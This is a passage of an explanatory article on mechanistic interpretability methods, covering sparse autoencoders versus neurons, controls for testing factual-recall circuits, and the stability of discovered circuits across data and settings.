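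After the researchers removed cities that GPT-2 small didn't know and those with names longer than one token, 40 were left. Pairing them gave 3,200 interventions, most of which served as training data for a mask that selects the features to swap. Chaudhary and Geiger compared the SAEs with two alternatives. One was the raw coordinates of the residual stream vector, which the paper calls neurons. The other was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to rotate the vector's axes until some of them control only the country. These are the results at layer 1 for changing the country:

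| Units | Country correct | Continent correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% |
| Supervised directions | 94% | 93% | 94% |
| OpenAI SAE (top-k) | 95% | 51% | 73% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84% | 24% | 54% |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with a second loss | 86% | 33% | 59% |

An intervention that did nothing would average about 50%, since the continent would always stay the same. Swapping raw coordinates nearly always changed the country, but the model then got the continent wrong more than half the time. The mask swapped 89% of the coordinates, nearly copying the whole vector. The OpenAI SAE did about as well as raw coordinates, and the other three did worse. At layer 5, the OpenAI SAE scored 70%, compared with 73% for raw coordinates and 94% for supervised directions.

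Reconstruction error explains some of the shortfall. When the layer 1 vector was passed through the Bloom SAE without swapping anything, the model kept 56% of its knowledge of the cities. It kept 95% with the OpenAI SAE and 1% with the last SAE in the table. The 1% is hard to reconcile with that SAE's 86% success in changing the country.

GPT-2 small is a weak model and these are early SAEs, but the supervised directions show that the model represents country and continent separately enough to change one without the other. None of the four SAEs captured that separation.

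### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons needed many more nodes than circuits made of SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that such comparisons used the wrong units. Earlier work treated the coordinates of an MLP's output vector as its neurons, whereas Arora and colleagues use the hidden units inside the MLP. The nonlinear function applies to each hidden unit separately, so the architecture gives each one a separate role.

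On the grammar task from Marks and colleagues' study, this made circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. The researchers then replaced integrated gradients with a method called RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed on each prompt and needs one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, which matched the SAE circuits.

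For capitals, Arora and colleagues used the Instruct version of the same model and 50 questions like the one about Dallas. They didn't compare neurons with SAE features on this task. On the Dallas question, their method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups that match Anthropic's, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", for instance, the model named the capitals of other states.

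A similar set of steps turned up in a different model with different units, but the match is only partly independent. The researchers already had Anthropic's categories, chose the neurons by their descriptions, and could pick a steering strength for each group between −4 and 4 times the normal activation. Some of the group labels also fit their neurons loosely. The "Dallas" group consists of one neuron whose description is mainly about Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas.

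The most convincing result involves a single neuron in layer 23 that responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value, which changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This range is much milder than the negative multiples used in the Haiku experiments, and the test covers the whole dataset. The result also suggests why Gemma makes halfway errors. The model may have retrieved Florida but had too weak a signal to go on to its capital.

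### Does each neuron have one job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American AI start-up, made the much broader claim that most neurons are understandable as they are. The blog thezvi quotes his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, at length. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

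Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. In 2020, he co-wrote a paper whose standard example of a muddled neuron was one in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks it responds to V shapes, which can appear in both a cat's face and the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

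He thinks that neurons acquire several meanings mostly by branching out from one. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If this is right, superposition explains much less than most researchers have assumed, so there is less need for SAEs to undo it.

In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model. The 90% figure is for a different model, so comparing it with the 1.7% overstates the progress. When the essay came out, the findings had not been peer reviewed and a technical companion paper had yet to appear.

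Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. This objection is serious because a broad enough description can unite almost anything. The V-shape explanation is stronger because it correctly predicts which other images activate the neuron. It is harder to argue that "Do it yourself" and "iy" involve the same job.

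Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one at a time can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may have a different function in combination with others. In factual recall, for example, a neuron for places in Texas would count as having one function, but that doesn't show whether the neuron is necessary for the model to answer "Austin".

Other specialists were apparently unexcited too. According to a post quoted by thezvi, the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely fine included Leo Gao, lead author of the paper behind the OpenAI SAE in the RAVEL test.

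### The case for sparse autoencoders

Lindsey and colleagues argue that the best way to judge an interpretability method, like a microscope, is by what researchers discover with it. By that standard, the Dallas graph is a success for transcoders. It came first, so Arora and colleagues knew what to look for when they turned to neurons. But if researchers can find the same steps in neurons, they have less reason to train a transcoder.

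Researchers need labelled examples to find the supervised directions that did best on RAVEL, so they must already suspect which attribute matters. An SAE needs no labels and could turn up an intermediate step that nobody expected. SAEs may also improve. Chaudhary and Geiger note that the OpenAI SAE, the best SAE in their test, uses a design that also did well on earlier measures of sparsity and reconstruction.

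Deng and colleagues similarly suggest that better designs than their standard SAEs might yield cleaner groups of features. The one alternative they tried, transcoders for the same model, gives little support for this so far. Steering with transcoders succeeded in only about 27% of cases on the translation task, compared with 64% to 98% for SAE groups.

Neurons need no extra training and involve no reconstruction error, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many of them for a person to interpret easily. They had to set aside more than 90% of the neurons in the Dallas circuit to get a diagram people can read.

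## Which controls show that a located circuit is real?

If a researcher suppresses a few features and the model stops answering "Paris", those features may be the circuit that retrieves France's capital. But they may only represent France, or any interference of that size may disrupt the model enough to make it fail. A control is a further experiment for which the claimed explanation and a rival predict different results.

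Take a hypothetical study of Gemma 2 2B, in which the researcher works as follows:

1. Choose 40 countries whose capital and currency the model knows, and set ten of them aside.
2. Apply attribution patching to a few prompts such as "The capital of France is", and select 12 SAE features that seem to take the model from France to Paris.
3. Ablate the 12 features by setting each to its average over prompts about many countries and many relations.
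4. Measure the margin, which is the score for "Paris" minus the average score for a fixed list of wrong answers.

The averages in step 3 have to cover different relations, and the wrong answers in step 4 should include other facts about France, such as "French", as well as other capitals. Otherwise the study would miss features for capitals in general.

Suppose the ablation lowers the margin from 5.0 to 1.0, a drop of 4.0. The rival explanations then lead to these predictions:

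| Rival explanation | Control | If the circuit is real | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage would do it | Ablate 999 matched random sets | Very few cause a drop of 4.0 | Many cause a drop of 4.0 |
| The features mean "France" or "capital" | Ask for France's currency and Japan's capital | Depends on the exact claim | One or both margins drop too |
| The circuit fits only the chosen prompts | Use new wordings and the ten unused countries | Similar drops | Drops no larger than for random sets |
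| The method finds structure anywhere | Repeat the search in an untrained model and with a random dictionary | Much weaker results | Similar results |
| The intervention itself causes the failure | Vary the type and strength of the ablation | Drops of the same kind, growing steadily | A drop with one type only, or only at extreme strengths |

### Would any damage do?

Random sets are a fair comparison only if they otherwise resemble the circuit. Most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so the researcher should pick random features that are active on that prompt, at the same layers and token positions as the circuit. Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task, so a circuit that includes this MLP will beat random sets from other layers for that reason alone.

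The control intervention should also be as large as the one being tested. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to do this for SAE features that represent the first letter of a word. On each prompt, the control moves the residual stream vector in a random direction, by the same distance that ablating the feature moves it. A second control uses features for other letters. This is probably the harder test, because the model may react more to a direction that the SAE learned from its activations than to a random one.

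Suppose the researcher in the capitals study ablates 999 matched random sets, and four of them lower the margin by at least 4.0. The permutation test then gives

*p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005*

Adding one to both counts includes the circuit itself as one of 1,000 sets. If the circuit were a random set, it would be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it would have a 5 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top five. Without the added ones, a circuit that beat all 999 random sets would have a p-value of zero, which no finite number of random sets can justify.

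This result holds for a single circuit chosen in advance. If the researcher tried 20 circuits and reported the best, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 20, giving 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 999 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so testing more than 50 circuits would require more sets. The researcher also has to measure the drop on prompts that played no part in choosing the features. Otherwise, even useless features could beat the random sets because they were selected for causing a large drop on those same prompts.

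*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied related tests to six published circuits, none of them for factual recall. Two were synthetic, meaning researchers had compiled a known program into a transformer and so knew the correct circuit. The other four came from trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 small: the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The remaining two are from much smaller models. One continues a repeated sequence, and the other predicts variable names in software documentation.

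One test compared the damage from removing each of these four circuits with the damage from removing 100 random circuits of the same size. A circuit passed if it was reliably more damaging than 90% of random circuits, which required it to be more damaging than at least 96 of the 100. All four passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could also include parts of the circuit under test, the circuit for variable names failed.

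Shi and colleagues also set three much stricter tests, which checked whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the rest of the model retains any information about the task, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections. The synthetic circuits passed, but the two from GPT-2 small failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, with little loss of faithfulness.

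A circuit can perform far better than a random one and still contain many unnecessary parts. In the capitals study, perhaps only five of the 12 features matter. Shi and colleagues check for this by adding random connections to a circuit, removing them again one at a time, and recording how much the output changes. A connection in the original circuit is probably unnecessary if removing it changes the output no more than removing a random one does. The same method should work for features.

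### France, capitals or the capital of France

The 12 features may lower the score for "Paris" because they represent France in any context, or because they represent capitals of any country. To find out, the researcher ablates the same features on three more prompts:

| What the features represent | Capital of France | Currency of France | Capital of Japan | Currency of Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
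| Only the link from France to Paris | drops | holds | holds | holds |
| France | drops | drops | holds | holds |
| Capitals | drops | holds | drops | holds |
| France and capitals, in separate features | drops | drops | drops | holds |
| Nothing in particular | drops | drops | drops | drops |

Only the first row fits the claim that the circuit handles a single fact. The additive account predicts the fourth row, since France features and capital features would each contribute part of the answer. The fourth row also fits the results of Deng and colleagues, who could change the country and the relation separately in this model. If the study produced that row, the researcher would have to give up the claim about a single fact, but the circuit could still be real. Ablating the France features and the capital features separately should then produce the second and third rows.

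Japan's currency involves neither France nor capitals, so it's the prompt that separates a circuit of this kind from general damage.

Comparing drops in the margin is safer than comparing accuracy. If "Paris" started with a margin of 2.0 and "euro" with 5.0, general damage that lowered both margins by 3.0 would make the model wrong only about the capital, so the damage would look specific if we measured only accuracy.

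The RAVEL benchmark applies the same idea to cities. If Chaudhary and Geiger had checked only whether the country changed, and not whether the continent stayed the same, the raw coordinates of GPT-2 small would have seemed to give almost perfect control.

### New countries and new wordings

A search through thousands of features can easily find 12 that matter for one sentence but not for others. The simplest check is to reword the prompt, for example to "France's capital city is called", and ablate the same features. In a check of this kind, Lv and colleagues found that two attention heads in GPT-2 small still helped to name capitals when the wording was changed to "X's capital is".

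The correct test on new countries depends on the claim. If the claim is about capitals in general, the same features have to matter for the ten countries that the researcher set aside. If the claim is about individual countries, the researcher has to test the method for selecting features, because features found for France can't be expected to work for Mongolia. The researcher uses the first 30 countries to fix the layers, the number of features and the type of ablation. The researcher then uses these settings to select new features for each of the other ten countries, with one wording for finding the features and another for testing them.

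For each of these countries, the researcher can compare the drop with the median drop from its matched random sets. A recipe no better than chance would beat the median about half the time. If each country, rather than each prompt, counts as one trial, the probability that such a recipe beats the median for all ten countries is 1 in 1,024, and for at least nine it is 11 in 1,024, or about 0.01.

The method researchers use to select features affects how well those features generalize to new prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared selection methods on four combinations of model and SAE. Ablating features chosen by gradient-based attribution had larger effects on held-out prompts than ablating features chosen because their activations correlated with the behaviour or because a simple classifier gave them a high weight. Where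 ablating a single feature had any effect, attribution predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, while the classifier did so in 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. A feature that is active whenever the model names a capital may therefore be a poor candidate for the circuit.

### What untrained models produce

If a researcher tests every feature in an SAE with 16,384 features at the 5% level, about 819 will pass by chance. Neuroscientists demonstrated this risk in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. They deliberately tested a very large number of places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and the usual analysis found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

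Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that multiple testing is only part of the problem for AI research, because many methods also give plausible results on networks with random weights. They propose repeating the whole analysis on randomised copies of the model. They calculate the p-value as in the permutation test above, but with random models instead of random sets of features.

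They tried this with linear classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, using 20 randomised copies each time:

- **Sentiment.** Classifiers trained on BERT's vectors could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But no layer was significantly better than the same layer in the randomised copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers passed.
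- **Places.** In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies kept the trained input vectors, which already contain some geography. The last layers still passed.

The last result is encouraging and the closest to factual recall, but the numbers don't quite match the description. According to the text, random layers make the coordinates harder to read off, but the reported fit is 0.12 before those layers and 0.38 after them. The test also uses only 20 random models, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A layer passes only if it beats all 20, and even then it would fail after a Bonferroni correction for testing just two layers.

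This problem can affect a circuit for capitals even though an untrained model can't name any. Faithfulness is a ratio, and an untrained model still gives slightly different scores to different prompts. Suppose its Paris-minus-Rome score is 0.02 on the France prompt and −0.01 on the Italy prompt. A circuit that scores 0.017 would have a faithfulness of (0.017 + 0.01) / 0.03 = 0.90, the same as the circuit for a trained model in the earlier example. Researchers should therefore also report the raw scores, and compare the circuit's size and faithfulness with those of circuits the same search finds in random models.

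The labels on SAE features need a similar check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. A second language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones on which the feature was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones. When the researchers replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector, the judgements were close to chance.

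This makes sense if many of the features just detect individual words. A random network still turns "France" into a different vector from "Italy", and an SAE can detect the difference. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens. A feature that responds only to "France" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has 2 bits. In trained models, entropy rose through the layers. In the randomised models it was mostly lower and didn't rise in this way.

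In the capitals study, a "France" feature at the word "France" is therefore poor evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned. A "Texas" feature active at the word "Dallas" is much better evidence, because an untrained network has not learned to connect the two.

### Random dictionaries

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this mainly for Gemma 2 2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using SAEs with 73,728 features. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, called soft-frozen, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

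They tested how well the SAEs could edit facts, again with RAVEL. The score averages success on the intended change and success on leaving other attributes alone:

| Feature directions | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | about 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen | similar, up to 0.78 |
| Random | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that editing performance can't show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is the weaker evidence for this because these SAEs could learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction of length 1 to have a learned part of length 0.6.

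The fully random directions are a cleaner test, and here training does help. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, and random directions achieve between a third and a half of the trained SAE's gain over that baseline, which is still a lot for directions that contain no information about the model. One likely reason is that RAVEL uses labelled examples to choose which features to swap, and with so many directions to choose from, some combination will move the vector roughly the right way.

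The researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data, for which they knew the correct features. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, some common and some very rare. All four types of SAE reconstructed the vectors fairly well, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the top-k type recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. If SAEs trained on language models behave the same way, they are more likely to have suitable features for a circuit about a common subject such as France than for one about a rare subject such as Guinea-Bissau.

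*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared learned SAE features with a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity. Each task was to match items between databases or formal languages, such as "trainstation" in one collection of facts and "RailwayStation" in another, by comparing their features in Gemma 2 9B, with more weight on rare features. A score of 1 means that the right match always comes first. The learned features did better on all 12 tasks. On the task where the random dictionary did worst, it scored 0.15 and the learned features scored 0.66. But for the collections in the train station example, the random dictionary scored 0.90 and the learned features 0.98. Without the control, most of that 0.98 could have been wrongly attributed to the SAE's training. The study included no interventions, so it supports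 the features as descriptions but doesn't show whether the model uses them.

### Is the intervention itself the cause?

An intervention can give a component a value it never has in normal use, and that may be why the output changes. For factual recall, the best evidence of this problem comes from Zhang and Nanda, who repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They compared the noise used in the original experiment with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum.

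Restoring five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. With a replaced subject, the peak was much less noticeable, whether measured by the probability of the answer or the logit difference. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many MLPs were restored together.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Their evidence comes from the Mary-and-John task, where one first-layer head is known to help by detecting the repeated name. With noise, the head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head appeared to harm performance. They don't conclude that noise always exaggerates the peak, since replacing tokens gave a sharper one in some arithmetic tasks.

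The two methods also measure slightly different things. Adding noise removes everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a famous building in a European capital, whereas substituting the Colosseum preserves these properties. Part of the peak with noise may therefore come from MLPs that process landmarks in general. On either explanation, the peak in the middle layers is weaker evidence than it first appeared about where the model retrieves a particular fact.

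In the capitals study, the researcher should therefore also test setting the 12 features to zero and, separately, to their values on other prompts. The drops needn't be equal. For example, the capital features hardly change when their values come from "The capital of Japan is", so a smaller drop would be unsurprising. If only one method produces a drop, the drop is more likely to come from the method than from the features. Shi and colleagues found that the method affected their results for the two GPT-2 small circuits. Strangely, replacing the circuit with values from another prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model, but this didn't happen when they used zeros.

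The strength of the intervention matters as well. Let 1 be a feature's normal activation and 0 its average, so that −2 pushes it well past the average in the opposite direction. The researcher measures the margin at several strengths:

| Strength | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the features | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 |
| The features matter only when pushed | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −3.0 |

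Both rows end with a wrong answer, so an experiment that used only a strength of −2 couldn't tell them apart. The second row wouldn't prove that the features are irrelevant, since self-repair could hide their contribution at 0. It would mean the researcher has found a way to steer the model but hasn't yet shown how the model normally gets to Paris. This check is especially relevant to the edits to capitals described earlier, because several of them used negative or greatly increased activations.

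Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that testing a feature at a single steering strength can miss much of its effect. They studied writing style in three small chat models. In Qwen3-1.7B, one feature was most active in texts where an AI explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at a high setting they disappeared. At half that setting, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The usual automatic checks for broken text detected no problems at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

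One effect in the same study survived its random control. When the researchers suppressed three features together, with labels related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder, the model filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text. With random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount, this happened in 6 of 2,400 answers. The random directions did cause damage, reducing the variety of words by a third, but rarely this particular kind. All the answers came from the same six prompts, so they are not fully independent, but the difference is large.

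The features passed this test, but the evidence for their labels was weaker. Suppressing the features together also spoiled recipes for tomato soup and instructions for changing a tyre, which have nothing to do with philosophy or wonder. The equivalent in the capitals study would be a circuit that outperforms all 999 random sets, but whose suppression also stops the model from naming Japan's currency.

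## Does the same circuit come back when the data or settings change?

The controls in the capitals study test a circuit that the researcher has already chosen. They don't show whether the same search would find that circuit again with a slightly different list of countries or another reasonable setting. Researchers have begun to measure this, but almost always on tasks other than factual recall.

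### Scores, an average and a cut-off

Most automatic searches score every edge on every prompt, usually by attribution patching, and keep the edges whose average score exceeds a cut-off. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that the resulting circuit is a statistical estimate, because the averages come from a sample of the prompts that could represent the task, much as an opinion poll samples voters.

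Here are hypothetical scores for four edges on five capital-city prompts:

| Edge | France | Japan | Kenya | Peru | Norway | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.90 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

With a cut-off of 0.50, the circuit consists of A and B. To test how much this depends on the choice of countries, the researcher can use the bootstrap, drawing five prompts at random with replacement from these five and repeating the search. If the draw includes Peru twice and leaves out Norway, B's average falls to 0.44 and C's rises to 0.58, so the circuit becomes A and C.

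The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap:

*overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them*

The two circuits share one edge out of three, so the overlap is 0.33, although no average score changed by more than 0.10. Small changes in score were enough to move one edge below the cut-off and another above it. The measure also counts every edge equally. Weighting edges by their scores would raise the overlap to 0.62, because both circuits contain A, by far the most important edge.

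More prompts would help, because the typical error of an average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. B's standard deviation is about half its average, so with 100 prompts the error would be about 0.025. If B's true average is 0.52, its sample average would still fall short of the cut-off in roughly one sample in five.

When Méloux and colleagues patched edges one by one in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its average. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the average. If the standard deviation doubles relative to the average, a researcher needs four times as many prompts to estimate the effect with the same relative precision.

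### A hundred resampled datasets

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits using three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, completing a date with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. For each combination of task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, ran the search on each, and compared all pairs of circuits. They also tried fresh prompts from the same generator, and paraphrases.

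The average overlap was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh prompts and 0.799 for paraphrases. If two circuits have the same number of edges, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.799 means about 89%.

These averages don't cover the same cases, however. The researchers ran the paraphrase test on only five combinations of model and task, for which the results were as follows:

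| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average of these five | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The bootstrap figure is therefore even lower on a like-for-like comparison. The overall average of 0.561 also includes a score of 1.00 for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit apparently consisted of a single edge.

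Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are sensitive to sampling noise but somewhat more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. The gap between the first two columns is puzzling, because bootstrap samples should differ from one another about as much as fresh samples of the same size do. Perhaps the fresh datasets were larger, which would make the averages steadier. Something else must have differed too, because on the Mary-and-John task in Llama, the circuits from the bootstrap disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, and those from fresh prompts on only 15%. The bootstrap results are good evidence that circuits can be unstable, but the comparison with paraphrases is hard to interpret.

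### How much overlap is enough?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap experiment, only the circuit with one edge met this standard.

A fixed threshold ignores how much overlap the amount of data allows. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies the circuits language models use to rate texts, offers better points of comparison. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B rated how far one statement follows from another. When the researchers reworded the instruction and repeated the search, the new circuit overlapped about 75% with the original. When they kept the wording and searched two halves of the data separately, the two circuits overlapped 65–70%, while random circuits overlapped less than 5%.

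The reworded circuit misses the 0.8 standard, but rewording changed it no more than resampling the data did. It scored slightly above the supposed ceiling, perhaps because each half of the data contains fewer prompts, which makes the averages noisier.

The overlap expected by chance depends on circuit size. Two random sets of *k* edges drawn from *N* overlap by about *k / (2N − k)*. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the usual graph, so the chance level is 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges and 0.18 for circuits of 10,000.

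High overlap between circuits doesn't show that they are faithful, meaning that they reproduce the model's behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a search that always returned the same circuit, whatever the task, would have perfect overlap. The paper introduces a method called CEAP, whose circuits overlap at least as much as those found by attribution patching with integrated gradients, but it found no consistent improvement in faithfulness.

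### Same prompts, different settings

Collecting more prompts reduces sampling noise, but not the differences that arise when researchers choose different settings. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of attribution patching on the same data in Llama Instruct. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, which seems to be the one most similar to the rest.

For the later-year task, the median circuit had 28 edges. Another version, which took the median of the scores instead of their sum and replaced activations with values from a corrupted prompt instead of averages, returned ten edges. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low overlap, which would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges. But seven of the smaller circuit's ten edges were missing from the larger one, and each circuit's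 answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts.

The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the Mary-and-John task and corresponds to a single shared edge. The circuits for this task had 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts. If none of the searches found a circuit that does the task, it isn't very surprising that they selected different edges. But for verb agreement, most of the circuits overlapped much more, even though they were no better at reproducing the model's answers.

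The circuit may have a stable core. The researchers also varied several settings at once for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The edge from the MLP in layer 10 to the output appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, and three others appeared in more than 80%. (The table lists only these four edges above 80%, although the caption gives the number as seven.) Reporting only these edges would give a less complete circuit, but other researchers would be more likely to find it.

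In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also corrupted prompts with noise at nine strengths. The selected edges changed with the noise strength, much as causal tracing results do.

### 15,840 ways to run one analysis

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether disagreements like these would change what a researcher says about a model. Mahale's motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a company based this documentation on a circuit, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

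Mahale's study uses GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task. Mahale varied seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the rule for circuit size, the prompt variant and the random seed used to sample prompts. All the options came from published software, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread, such as "early layers, distributed".

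The plan had 18,480 combinations, but every run with one search objective crashed, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit satisfied the size rule. The other 7,561 each produced a claim, and two combinations chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. With nine possible claims, the highest possible rate of disagreement is about 89%. The most common claim attributed the behaviour to early layers (41.1%), and the next most common attributed it to late layers (28.5%).

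Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A circuit with thousands of edges involves most of the model's components, so the program describes it as distributed. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement fell to 27.1%.

That figure averages two very different groups. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges produced the same claim. Among smaller circuits, the paper's breakdown by size implies that about 45% of pairs disagreed. Circuits are usually meant to isolate a small part of the model, so 45% is probably the more relevant number.

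Discovered circuits are more consistent than random circuits of the same size. They led to different claims in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. This advantage holds for circuits of up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, random circuits are more consistent, but only because a random set of that size includes almost every component and nearly always yields the same claim.

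Even if everyone used the same metric, the most influential choice, 59.4% of pairs would still disagree. Fixing the random seed reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.1 percentage points. This is consistent with the bootstrap results, because the other six choices still varied and already made most claims differ. A claim about early or late layers can also remain true when many individual edges drop out of the circuit.

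The study is a preprint by one author on one model and one task, and a planned repetition on Pythia-160m had not yet been run. More than half of the combinations were discarded, and the rest are unbalanced, with one of the four metrics accounting for 52% of the remaining circuits instead of the planned 25%. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, including some that few researchers would choose. The 73.2% therefore measures how much freedom the software allows, and two experienced analysts might well disagree less often.

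### Can faithfulness settle it?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, shows that the way researchers calculate faithfulness can change which circuit ranks as more faithful. When two searches return different circuits, the choice of calculation can therefore affect which one researchers prefer.

Researchers rescored published circuits using different methods. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit was originally reported to recover 87% of the full model's performance. Its score was considerably higher when they ablated individual edges instead of whole components, and the version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%. Ablating all token positions, instead of just those outside the circuit, lowered the score. So did replacing activations with their values on another prompt instead of their average over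 many prompts. The number of prompts in that average also affected the score.

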